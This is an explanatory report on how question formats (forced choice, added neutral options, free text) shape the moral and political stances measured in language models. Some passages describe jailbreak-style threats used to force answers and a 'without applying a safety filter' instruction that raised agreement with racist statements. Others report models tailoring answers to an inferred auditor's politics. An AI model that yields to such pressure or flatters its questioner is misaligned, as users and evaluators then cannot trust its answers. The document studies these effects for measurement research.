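# Forced-Choice and Open-Ended Questions in Measuring the Moral Positions of Language Models

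## How a language model is asked for a moral position

People ask chat models like ChatGPT and Claude moral questions, such as whether a friend deserves the truth or whether the rich pay too little tax. To describe the values that a model expresses, researchers ask it many such questions and note which side each answer supports. The recorded stance is that side and, if the method captures it, how strongly the answer supports it.

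Interest in the moral positions of language models is partly practical, because models now screen content, advise people on consequential questions and grade the output of other models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) points out that the usual test of such systems produces a binary answer (approve or oppose, pass or fail). Evaluators then read that answer as the model's judgment.

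A model's recorded stance depends partly on the kinds of answer the question allows. A model given two options may choose one of them, but the same model may choose "it depends" if that is offered as a third. A change in the recorded stance is called a flip when only the form of the question has changed.

### From a question to an answer

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, but it can also be a single letter such as "A". At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

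A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities. At any other temperature T above zero, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 40%, about 60 runs in 100 will produce "A" at temperature 1, and about 69 will at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so every run produces "A" and the results no longer show that "B" had a 40% probability.

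The sampling temperature matters a good deal when the model is nearly evenly split on a question. If a small change of wording moves the probability of "A" from 51% to 49%, a researcher working at temperature zero sees the answer reverse, while one who draws a hundred answers at temperature 1 would hardly notice. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they reply, and the probability of "A" then depends on what that reasoning happens to contain.

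Studies use different sampling temperatures. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, set the temperature to zero to make the answers reproducible. Huang sampled at temperature 1 and sent each question in a separate request, without the others in context. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, explain that the choice of temperature is contested. They cite Miller's warning that temperature zero can bias an estimate; in his true/false example, the expected value rises from 2/3 to 3/4 when the temperature drops from 1 to 0. Temperature zero also does not guarantee identical answers. The company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different completions.

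After a language model has learned to predict the next token, developers make it a useful assistant by training it further on example replies and on ratings of its own replies. This later training teaches it to follow instructions and usually to treat contested subjects with some care. These can conflict when a moral question comes with an instruction to reply with one letter, because the trained caution makes a discussion or a disclaimer more likely. Röttger and colleagues found this caution in models from 2023. They sampled 100 answers that had not settled on any of the listed options, and in 95% of them the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion.

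An answer that discusses the question without committing to a side is a hedge. Some formats leave room for one and others do not.

### One dilemma in four formats

A person facing an ordinary moral choice might write, "My neighbour is 81 and lives alone. Last week he fell in his kitchen. He wasn't hurt, and he made me promise not to tell his daughter. She has just phoned to ask how he is." The table below keeps these sentences fixed and varies only what comes after them. The answers are invented for illustration.

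| Format | What follows the case | Illustrative answer | Recorded stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Should I tell her about the fall? Reply with A or B only. A: Tell her. B: Keep the promise. | "A" | Tell her |
| Expanded choice | Should I tell her about the fall? Reply with A, B or C only. A: Tell her. B: Keep the promise. C: It depends. | "C" | Neutral |
| Free-text verdict | Decide whether I should tell her about the fall, and give the decision in your own words. | "Tell her. He lives alone, and she can't help with a risk she doesn't know about. Let him know first that you're going to." | Tell her |
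| Free-text advice | Nothing | "That's an awkward spot. Could you go round tonight and ask him to ring her himself? If he falls again, the promise should count for less." | Unclear |

In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the listed answers, none of which is neutral. The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that researchers have often given to models, uses this format, offering two grades of agreement and two of disagreement for each of its 62 statements. An expanded choice keeps the list but includes a neutral answer, such as "equal" or "it depends". In the table, the answer changes from "A" to "C", but this does not show that the model weighs promises differently in the second row, because a weak leaning towards telling the daughter could produce both answers.

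The last two formats give the model no list of answers, and either can fairly be called "open-ended", but they set different tasks. A free-text verdict requires the model to state a decision in its own words. In Huang's version, the model is given a scenario and two courses of action and states which it would take, without a scale, letters or a yes or no. A second language model, called a judge model, then classifies the statement as favouring one course, favouring the other, or making no clear commitment.

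In free-text advice, the researcher gives the model a case without asking for a verdict, and the model replies as it would to any user. It can ask a question or suggest something the researcher never thought of, which makes its reply hard to classify. For example, if a user has promised a neighbour to keep something from his daughter, the model might suggest asking him to ring her himself. This keeps the promise for tonight, but it is also meant to lead to her finding out. One reader would record the reply as "keep the promise" and another as a hedge.

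A model that gives no verdict has avoided the task if the question required one, but if nobody asked for a verdict, its absence is little evidence of whether the model would take a side. A report that a model "became neutral" in open-ended questions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the researchers asked for a verdict.

Some prompts fall between forced-choice and open-ended questions. Röttger and colleagues build their prompts from up to four parts: a question about the model's opinion, a statement to react to, a list of options, and an instruction to choose. The last two are optional. If a researcher includes the options but leaves out the instruction, the model may give an answer that is not on the list. Researchers can therefore study the effect of the options separately from the effect of the instruction.

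### Questionnaires made for people

Many of these methods come from research on people. Didenko and colleagues review fourteen instruments for measuring the values or cultural orientation of language models. Five use human questionnaires with their original wording and response formats. Another four draw on established test batteries, survey waves or outside collections of items, and the remaining five use new items written by their designers.

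Existing multiple-choice questionnaires are attractive because they come with human answers to compare with the model's. Fixed options also standardise the answers and make them cheap to process. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, give these as the two main advantages of closed questions, which supply a list of answers. Röttger and colleagues object that real users do not typically talk to models in this format, so the results may be a poor guide to the answers those users receive.

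In the older survey literature, Kalton and Schuman stress that answers to an opinion question cannot be checked against an external true value, whereas an answer about hourly pay could in principle be checked against a payslip. Survey researchers therefore turned to split-ballot experiments, in which they gave two versions of a question to two comparable samples and compared the results. Such an experiment can show that the form of a question affects the answers, but usually not which form is better.

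Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of these experiments and collected their work in a 1981 book, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. In one comparison, which Kalton and Schuman describe in detail, respondents said what they most prefer in a job. Some chose from a card with five entries, and 59.1% of them picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Others answered in their own words, and only 21.3% of their answers fitted that category. The share for chances of advancement was 17.2% with the card and 1.8% without it. Nearly 60% of the free answers named things the card did not list, such as pleasant work or good conditions.

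To test whether the answers on the card had just been poorly chosen, Schuman and Presser rebuilt the list from the free answers and ran two more experiments. The new list still covered only 58% of what people said unprompted, and the open and closed forms continued to give different proportions.

Free answers are not necessarily more accurate than closed ones. High income and job security drew almost identical shares in both forms of the first experiment. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that a properly constructed closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one. Someone who does not mention accomplishment may not value it, or may have taken it for granted.

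People also tend to choose from the answers they are offered. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that few respondents, if any, could have known about, 30% expressed a view. Adding an explicit "no opinion" option cut this to 10% or less. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports a similar test from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, which asked whether local courts treat criminals too harshly or not harshly enough. In 1974, 6.8% of respondents said they did not know when the interviewer had not mentioned that answer, and 29.0% did when the interviewer had. Mentioning it barely changed the balance among those who took a position, with about 84% wanting harsher courts when it was not mentioned and about 85% when it was.

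Offering a middle answer sometimes changes the balance between the two sides. In a series of experiments by Presser and Schuman, it raised the neutral share by 10 to 20 percentage points and left the balance roughly the same. In another series, by Kalton and colleagues, it raised the neutral share by 15 to 49 points, and the balance shifted in two of the three experiments with a three-point scale. So a researcher cannot assume that people who would choose a neutral answer will split in the same proportion as everyone else when that answer is removed.

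People tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser wrote two opposite statements, one blaming crime more on individuals than on social conditions and the other the reverse. A person who agrees with the first should disagree with the second, but 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame and only 43.2% disagreed with the opposite claim.

In a related result from Schuman and Scott, 47.0% of respondents in 1974 agreed that men are better suited emotionally for politics than women, while 33.1% chose that view when the alternatives were spelled out. Schuman and Scott call the second version "forced choice", but it included the answer that men and women are equally suited, so it is an expanded choice in this report's terms. The 14-point gap may therefore reflect both a tendency to agree with statements and the effect of offering a neutral answer.

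The order of the options made less difference in the studies that Kalton and Schuman review. People reading a list slightly favoured the first entry. Results for lists read aloud conflicted, and the effects in four experiments were around two percentage points. The order of a sequence of questions could matter far more, even for factual questions. Interviewers who first asked whether family income exceeded $5,000 and worked upwards until they heard a "no" recorded 37.5% of respondents at $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% when they started from $25,000 and worked down to the first "yes".

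Experienced survey analysts responded by distrusting raw percentages and relying on comparisons between answers to the same form of a question. This often works. Between 1974 and 1982, the share of respondents who considered men better suited to politics fell by about nine points on both versions of the question, so analysts would have found the trend with either one. But the form can also affect the comparison. In the job experiment, men were more likely than women to value pay when they chose from the card, but not when they answered in their own words.

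To explain these responses, Krosnick (1991) proposes in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* that some people settle for a merely satisfactory answer when a good one would take considerable effort. He calls this satisficing. Respondents may take the first reasonable option, agree with whatever the question asserts, say "don't know", or choose at random. Researchers still dispute how much satisficing explains "don't know" answers. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* re-examines the conventional view that offering the option mainly encourages people to skip the thinking.

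Krosnick's explanation may not apply to language models, even where the effects look alike, because it rests on the mental effort of answering, and a model that favours the first option need not be saving any. Didenko and colleagues note that survey researchers have traced the direction of order effects to whether people see or hear the options, a distinction that does not transfer directly to a system that processes text. Models are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can give both versions of a question to the same model in separate requests and see whether its answer changes. Split-ballot experiments with people need separate samples because a person remembers the first version.

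It is harder to say what the flip means. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people answer survey questions from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads at that moment, rather than from reasonably well-formed attitudes that the survey simply records. On that view, there may be no finished attitude for a badly designed question to distort.

The same doubt applies to the neighbour's fall. The promise, the risk and the daughter's call are identical in every row of the table, so differences in moral content cannot explain a change in the recorded stance. The stance might reflect a real leaning that one format captures better than another, or a pull towards a letter or word that has little to do with promises. The model may also have no settled leaning on the case, so that requiring an answer helps create the stance the researcher records. This last possibility is the easiest to start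 testing, because a researcher can remove the requirement and see whether the model still picks a side.

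## The instruction to pick an answer

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues tested ten models without the instruction to pick an answer. They gave the models the statements of the Political Compass Test, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", and listed the test's four answers. A model that took neither side had to give an answer that wasn't on the list. Newer models have since replaced all ten, but later researchers have reused the prompts.

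Earlier researchers had rarely allowed such departures. Röttger and colleagues found twelve papers that had given the test to a language model, and ten used a prompt meant to make the model choose exactly one option. The other two let the model write freely and used a classifier to sort its text into agreement or disagreement. Some researchers thought the instruction would reveal a model's real views. Ghafouri and colleagues (2023), for example, described it as giving the model freedom to show its biases. Others just needed answers they could score. According to *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), researchers still measure political stance mostly by adapting human surveys and treating the forced choice as the model's position.

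A researcher can also fill in the answers that a model does not give. Rozado (2024), whose paper is among the ten, repeated each question up to ten times until he got a valid answer, and picked one at random if he never did. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the test's private scoring formula and found that random answers put a model, on average, at the exact centre of the compass, so a model that refused every question would tend to look like a moderate if its answers were filled in at random.

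### Models that would not choose

Without an instruction to choose, none of the ten models gave a valid answer to every statement. Röttger and colleagues added instructions of increasing force. The mildest was "Only answer with the label." The next also said that the model had to pick one of the four options. A stronger version added "or I will lose my job", and the strongest added that the user's grandmother would die. The researchers borrowed the idea of threats from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

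| Model | Valid answers with no instruction to choose | What happened when the researchers added one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | None | Few or no valid answers, however strong the instruction |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | None for one version, a single answer for the other | At least 80.6% valid; the older version answered more often under stronger instructions |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with the plain instructions, but stopped answering when the prompt included a threat |
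| Zephyr | None | Answered most often under the mildest instruction |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Answered most often under the mildest instruction |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid under every instruction |

More forceful instructions did not reliably produce more answers, and the same sentence could make one model answer and another stop answering. This affects which models a study can describe. GPT-4 was the most capable model in the group, but it gave too few answers to be placed on the compass. Röttger and colleagues used only Mistral 7B v0.1 and one version of GPT-3.5 in their later experiments, because these answered most often.

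The experiment measured how often each model answered under each instruction, but did not compare the sides a model took under mild and strong instructions. It therefore shows that pressure produces answers that would otherwise be missing, but not whether it changes answers the model would have given anyway.

Few of the missing answers were refusals. Of the 100 invalid replies that Röttger and colleagues read, 63% argued for both sides, 22% argued for one side, and 6% declined to answer. The test's scoring treats a balanced discussion the same as a refusal. Nearly all the replies said that the model had no opinion, so most of the one-sided replies must have said this and then argued for one side.

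Current assistants also differ in whether they take a side, and their willingness can depend on the user. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The simulated user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT took a position with every kind of user and matched it to the user's politics, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with anyone else. All six systems agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so they were able to take sides. These refusal rates can't be compared with the 6% above, because Timoneda also counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal.

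### Rewording the question

When a model does answer, small changes to the question can reverse its choice. Röttger and colleagues kept the instruction about losing a job and wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view on the following proposition". Mistral both agreed and disagreed with 14 of the 62 statements, depending on the version, and GPT-3.5 did so with 23. For instance, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

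These reversals also moved the overall scores. The test places each respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, both running from −10 to +10. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale with one wording, and −3.2 and −4.4 with another. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter, but their extreme positions were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the same test in 2020.

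Sampling at temperature zero may have exaggerated the contradictions. Debevc and colleagues later measured the effect of temperature in four larger models. At lower temperatures, the models' answers to each prompt were more definite but varied more from one prompt to another, and the total variation stayed roughly constant. Some of the 14 and 23 contradictions could therefore come from statements on which the model was almost evenly split.

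Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tested the effect of wording more systematically. They gave the same ten wordings to four small open models and varied three settings that control how software picks tokens, including temperature. One setting affected average scores in some models, but the settings otherwise made little difference. Wording significantly affected the economic scores of all four models, but the social scores of only one. Wording also affected most scales of a second questionnaire, the 8 Values Test. The small effect of temperature is consistent with the previous result, because Kamal and colleagues compared average scores, while Debevc and colleagues measured how much scores varied between prompts.

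Kamal and colleagues also trained each model further on eight datasets, one at a time. Four contained political text, such as news articles, and four contained non-political text, such as film reviews and summaries of scientific papers. They planned 2,880 tests but ended up with 2,693, because they discarded any test in which a retrained model could not answer every statement. Training on non-political text shifted the scores about as often as training on political text. For Mistral, all eight datasets produced a significant shift on both scales.

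They conclude that the political content of the training text makes no difference, but their results don't support a claim that strong. They counted how often a significant shift occurred, and two significant shifts can differ greatly in size. For example, training Gemma on film reviews moved its social score by about 0.4 points, while training it on political news moved it by 2.0. Still, answers to a political questionnaire should not change much after training on film reviews, so the forced answers must partly reflect something that ordinary training can disturb.

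Kamal and colleagues say that people, unlike the models, would not change their answers because of a different framing or some mathematical formulae, but they did not test this. Schuman and Presser's survey experiments show that people do respond to the form of a question, although those experiments changed much more than a word such as "view". Röttger and colleagues make the more cautious claim that people are somewhat sensitive to wording and models are far more sensitive.

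### Free text that still demands a side

Röttger and colleagues also asked Mistral and GPT-3.5 to give an opinion on each statement in their own words, without a list of answers. Their ten prompts placed the model in situations such as writing a blog post, speaking on a podcast or answering a reporter in the street. GPT-4 then classified each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its labels matched human labels for 99% of the checked replies from Mistral and 100% of those from GPT-3.5.

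GPT-3.5 moved from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model moved the other way on any statement. The free-text answers were also somewhat more consistent, with contradictions on 13 statements for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral. This consistency may only reflect a general tendency to disagree, since 79% of the 200 replies that the researchers labelled by hand disagreed with the statement.

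Röttger and colleagues report that 84.6% of GPT-3.5's changes on the social scale and 69.2% of Mistral's were towards the libertarian end, and that about two thirds of the economic changes were towards the right. The social result may simply reflect a greater tendency to disagree. According to Debevc and colleagues, agreement moves the score in the same direction on 31 of the 43 statements that count towards the social scale, so a model that became more inclined to disagree with everything would move along that scale for reasons unrelated to politics. This cannot explain the rightward changes, because the economic statements are evenly balanced, but those changes are based on fewer statements.

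The free-text prompt also required the model to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing". The setting changed along with the format, and a blog post or podcast invites a firmer opinion than a questionnaire does. The comparison therefore shows that the recorded stance depends on more than the instruction to choose, but not what either model would tell a user who mentioned the same issue without asking for a decision.

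### Does a forced answer reveal a lean?

Röttger and colleagues argue from the missing answers that if a model would not normally pick a side, researchers have no good reason to draw conclusions about it from the side it picks when forced to. They also recommend limiting any claim about a model's values to the setting in which it was tested.

The argument holds if the aim is to predict what users will read. Someone who asks about taxes and receives arguments for both sides never sees the answer a researcher could have extracted. But some users do force a choice, for example when they have a model approve or reject a post. And a model trained to be cautious might lean towards one side without volunteering it, in which case the instruction would reveal a real leaning. The American survey about courts offers a human precedent, since offering "don't know" barely changed the balance among those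 who took a position.

When forced to pick an answer, GPT-3.5 did not choose at random. It contradicted itself across ten wordings on 23 of the 62 statements, whereas random choices would have led to contradictions on nearly all of them. But this consistency does not prove that it responded to the statements. The options stayed in the same order throughout, so a habit of choosing a particular label would also have produced consistent answers.

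Debevc and colleagues designed their main experiment to rule out such habits. They tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families with the most complete form of forcing available. They read the probabilities of the four answer labels rather than waiting for a reply, ignored every other token, and rescaled the four to add up to one. This method produces a full answer even if a model gives the labels a combined probability of only 2% and would almost certainly begin with a disclaimer. They also reversed the order of the options and the labels in different runs, so that a preference for a position or a letter would cancel out.

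They then checked how often each model's most likely answer pointed towards the left on the economic scale or the libertarian end of the social scale. Chance alone would give 50%. The largest Gemma model reached 71% on the economic scale and 70% on the social scale, and the largest Qwen model reached 67% and 69%. The answer format does not explain this lean, though about three in ten of these models' answers go against it. The smallest Gemma model scored 50% on both scales, yet it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on almost 80% of the statements. Forced answers can therefore look emphatic without containing any detectable political position.

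Research on stereotypes also supports the idea of a hidden lean. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two options that differed in gender, race or religion, with too little information to justify either choice. They then added a third option, "Prefer not to answer". If caution had hidden a lean, the remaining answers should resemble the forced ones. They did on RedditBias, a set of stereotyped sentences. One Qwen model declined 44% of the time, but when it did choose, the gap between its two choices was 71 percentage points, close to the 68 points when it had to choose.

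The match was worse where models declined most. On BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, the main ten models declined between 80% and nearly 100% of the time, and the gap shrank by more than five points for nine of them. Röttger and colleagues are concerned about cases like this, where a model would normally decline to answer. The few questions that the models did answer may be unusual, so the mismatch does not prove that the forced answers were meaningless. Still, researchers cannot assume that a forced answer shows what the model would have said if it had been free to choose. Caution is also needed beyond stereotypes, since *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that forced comparisons often hide neutrality that appears once a neutral answer is available.

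Marcuzzi and colleagues also looked at responses that described the choice as random. They swapped the order of the two options and checked whether the model chose the same person or sentence again. Random choices would match half the time, but most models repeated their choice much more often, up to 100% of the time on one test. A model's claim to have no preference is therefore weak evidence that it has none. These preferences may not be moral, however. A model may associate a job with men because its training text does, without holding that men should have the job.

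### When the demand changes the answer

Forcing an answer reveals a hidden lean only if it removes caution and leaves everything else alone. Debevc and colleagues found a case where this condition fails. In a separate test, models wrote a reply in English and then matched it to one of the four options. Some prompts included an instruction to accept the statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". This instruction raised agreement with the statement about racial superiority by an average of 1.3 steps on the four-step scale, and agreement with "Astrology accurately explains many things" by 1.2 steps.

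The instruction probably made the models more willing to agree with whatever the statement said. If it had only uncovered hidden views, the models would have to believe in astrology. Debevc and colleagues picked these examples from the largest changes after seeing the results, so the exact sizes may not hold up in another experiment. But the instruction moved the overall social score in the same direction in all twelve versions of the models they tested.

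A model may also infer something about the person asking from a multiple-choice question. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave the Political Compass Test and two sets of American survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 500 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the prompt introduced the user as a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

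Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models who was probably asking the questions when the prompt didn't identify the user. In 94% of the replies, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. For the 30 most divisive questions, they identified the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel infer that audits partly measure how models adapt to the supposed researcher. The evidence is suggestive, but a model's explanation of its answer may not match what produced it. Telling the models that the user was an academic auditor changed the results by no more than five points. We would expect such a small change if the models had already assumed the user was a researcher, but also if this made no difference to their answers.

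### Forced answers under many personas

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, tried to find out what stays the same when the context changes. They told seven models to play 200 randomly generated people, who differed in age, religion, occupation, country and other characteristics. The models answered two questionnaires about morality and values as each character, on a six-point scale with no neutral midpoint. The prompt ended, "Your response should always point to a specific letter option." When a reply was longer than a letter, another model converted it into one of the options.

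On average, about 60% of the answers to a question fell on a single option. Lee and colleagues call this stability "inertia". They measure it as 1 − H/log₂ 6, where H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they spread across the six options. Inertia is 0 if the answers are spread evenly and 1 if every character gives the same answer. It was highest for questions about fairness (0.50) and harm (0.46), and much lower for loyalty to one's group (0.20), authority (0.19) and purity (0.17).

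The difference may partly come from the questions. One statement about harm is that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person could do. Two of the models agreed strongly in over 90% of their answers, but people of different religions and occupations might largely agree too, so stable answers to this statement do not show that a model is ignoring its assigned character. The lower scores for authority and purity also make it easier to reconcile this study with that of Törnberg and Schimmel, who used questions that divide people by party and found large changes.

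Lee and colleagues recognise that forcing a choice might create the consistency they observed. To check, they ranked the values by the models' average answers with and without a persona. The correlations between the rankings were 0.90 to 0.98. Lee and colleagues conclude that the format seems to reveal an order already present in the model.

The check cannot support that conclusion, because it changes only the persona and keeps the forced format in both conditions. If the format produced the ranking, it could do so with or without a persona, and the correlation would be just as high. Another of their tests suggests that the form of the questionnaire matters. When they shuffled the questions, harm dropped from first to second among the five moral concerns, purity rose to first, and group loyalty fell from third to last. To isolate the effect of the forced format, a researcher would have to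 compare the forced-choice ranking with one based on the same models' answers when they did not have to choose a letter.

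## Neutral answers, hedging and added options

In an expanded choice, a model can pick the neutral answer instead of taking a side, which makes such replies easy to count. But the count is hard to interpret, because a model could pick that answer for several quite different reasons.

### What a neutral reply would mean if it were sincere

The table below returns to the neighbour's fall and the promise not to tell his daughter, again with invented replies.

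| Kind of reply | Example | What it would mean if sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'd rather not answer that." | The model won't take part. This reveals nothing about how it weighs the reasons. |
| Disclaimer | "As an AI, I don't have moral opinions." | The model has no stance on this question or on any other moral question. |
| Arguments for both sides | "A promise matters, but so does his safety." | Both reasons count, and the model leaves open which counts for more. |
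| Conditional answer | "Tell her if he has fallen before. If not, keep the promise." | The model has a stance on each version of the case, but doesn't know which version this is. |
| Declared indifference | "Both choices are equally good." | The reasons balance. |
| Request for facts | "Has he fallen before?" | A missing fact could settle the matter. |

Some of these replies can be tested. If a model asks whether the neighbour has fallen before, a researcher can supply the answer and see whether the model then decides. Likewise, a model that gives a conditional answer should give a plain one once the researcher specifies whether the condition holds. A model that claims to have no moral opinions should not later condemn cruelty to animals.

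Indifference can also be tested. If telling the daughter and keeping the promise are equally good, a small improvement to one of them should make it the better choice. Suppose the prompt adds that the daughter is calm and would not fuss over her father. If the model still rates the options as equal, its answer may mean that promises and safety are too different to compare. Philosophers distinguish this incomparability from equality, but lists of answers seldom offer the two as separate options.

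### "Equal" and "depends"

*Mind the Gap* shows how much neutral answers can change a result. It compares the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract (stated preferences) with the values behind their choices in particular cases (revealed preferences). Both kinds of preference concerned the same 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, which earlier researchers had drawn from the published principles of OpenAI and Anthropic.

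To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked models which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict. They asked about every pair in both orders, using five wordings. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions, for example while monitoring a clinical trial. A language model had already labelled the values that supported each action. When a model chose an action, the researchers counted a win for the values supporting that action over those supporting the other.

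The researchers ran both parts as a forced choice and then as an expanded choice, which added "equal" and "depends". The "depends" option read roughly "it depends / cannot decide" in most wordings and "cannot say without more details" in one. A model would therefore have picked the same letter whether it lacked a fact it needed or could not decide.

In the abstract comparisons, models gave neutral answers, ranking neither value above the other, between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The models differed more on the dilemmas. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still chose a side, while Mistral's 8B models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma. Google's Gemma 3 4B chose "equal" about 70% of the time.

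The researchers then ranked the 16 values for each model, once from its stated preferences and once from its revealed ones, leaving out all neutral answers. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Where the model could answer neutrally | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
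|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only in the abstract comparisons | Higher across the models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

A researcher could therefore report that the largest Llama 3.1 model barely acts on its stated values, or that it largely does, depending on whether the abstract questions included a neutral answer.

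The format also affected whether more capable models had better-matched rankings. They tended to when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, with a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. This trend is tentative, because a second standard measure of correlation gave 0.42, which was not statistically significant. The other two formats showed no such trend.

### How dropping neutral answers can help or hurt

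According to *Mind the Gap*, the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 occurs because allowing a neutral answer filters out near-ties, which a forced choice records in the same way as firm preferences.

In an invented example, a model ranks three values, and a researcher asks about each pair ten times. The model's choices in the dilemmas put truthfulness first, care second and creativity third.

| Comparison | Forced choice | Neutral answer added |
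|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness against care | 2 to 8 | 2 to 0, and 8 neutral |
| Truthfulness against creativity | 5 to 5 | 5 to 0, and 5 neutral |
| Care against creativity | 6 to 4 | 3 to 0, and 7 neutral |

In the forced choice, care wins 14 of its 20 comparisons, creativity 9 and truthfulness 7. Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. The difference is two for truthfulness and one for each of the others, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the correlation is −0.5.

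When the neutral answers are removed, truthfulness wins all 7 of its remaining comparisons, care wins 3 of 5, and creativity wins none of 8. The stated ranking then matches the ranking from the dilemmas exactly, with a correlation of 1. The model's firm preferences did not change, but in the forced choice a slight pull towards the word "care" had outweighed them.

The example assumes that the dropped answers were mostly noise. If the eight votes for care had reflected a mild but real preference, dropping them would have lost information. The filter explanation still looks right for the abstract questions, because losing answers at random would usually weaken a correlation, and here the correlation rose across many models.

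In the dilemmas, the same procedure can remove almost all the answers. Suppose the model in the example answers "depends" to all but three dilemmas. In those three, creativity beats care, care beats truthfulness, and creativity beats truthfulness. The revealed ranking is then the reverse of the stated one, and the correlation drops from 1 to −1. If a different three dilemmas had remained, the correlation could have stayed at 1. The remaining dilemmas may also be ones in which one action was so extreme that any model would have rejected it.

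A correlation near zero in this last format is therefore weak evidence that a model acts against its stated values. It may only mean that the model rarely chose a side. The paper draws a similar conclusion and recommends that future studies measure neutrality directly instead of discarding neutral answers.

They also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions and telling it to favor the higher-ranked value. This rarely helped and often made the match worse, including for every Claude model tested. Earlier work by Liu and colleagues had found an improvement of about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. The instructions may have failed because a model has to decide for itself which values each action serves, and it may disagree with the labels the researchers used for scoring.

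### When models ignore the neutral answer

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two patients should get a kidney. The models could avoid choosing between the patients but hardly ever did. They were told that the patient who did not get the kidney would probably die within a year. The patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, and how many children depended on them. The 14 pairs came from an earlier study of people, and each model went through the set 60 times.

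In one version, the models could choose Patient A, Patient B or "Flip a coin". People chose the coin flip in nearly all kinds of case, while the models chose it in very few. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people did.

The researchers then replaced the coin with other answers: that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or "I need more information". Models still rarely chose these answers, although the wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

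The models were also more uniform than people when there was no third answer. About 17% of human choices went against the majority's choice for that pair. For the eight models with reported figures, the share ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. Part of this gap is expected, since the human answers came from many people and each model's answers came from one system.

The models' decisive answers sometimes depended on the order in which the patients were described. When the researchers described Patient B before Patient A, Gemini 1.5 Pro changed its preferred patient in 3 of the 14 pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 5. Nearly all of these changes occurred where the patients had different numbers of dependants. A coin toss would have been a reasonable answer in the cases where order alone changed who got the kidney.

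### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results differ partly because they tested different models, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 3 4B was in both and behaved differently in each. In *Mind the Gap*, it chose "equal" about 70% of the time. In a later part of the kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues gave it cases with a coin option, and it never showed indecision before they trained it further.

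The neutral answers also differed in that flipping a coin decides which patient gets the kidney, while "It depends" postpones the decision. A model might think a lottery is the wrong way to choose between a heavy drinker and a patient who doesn't drink, without being sure that the non-drinker deserves priority. But models seldom chose "I need more information" either, although it also postpones the decision.

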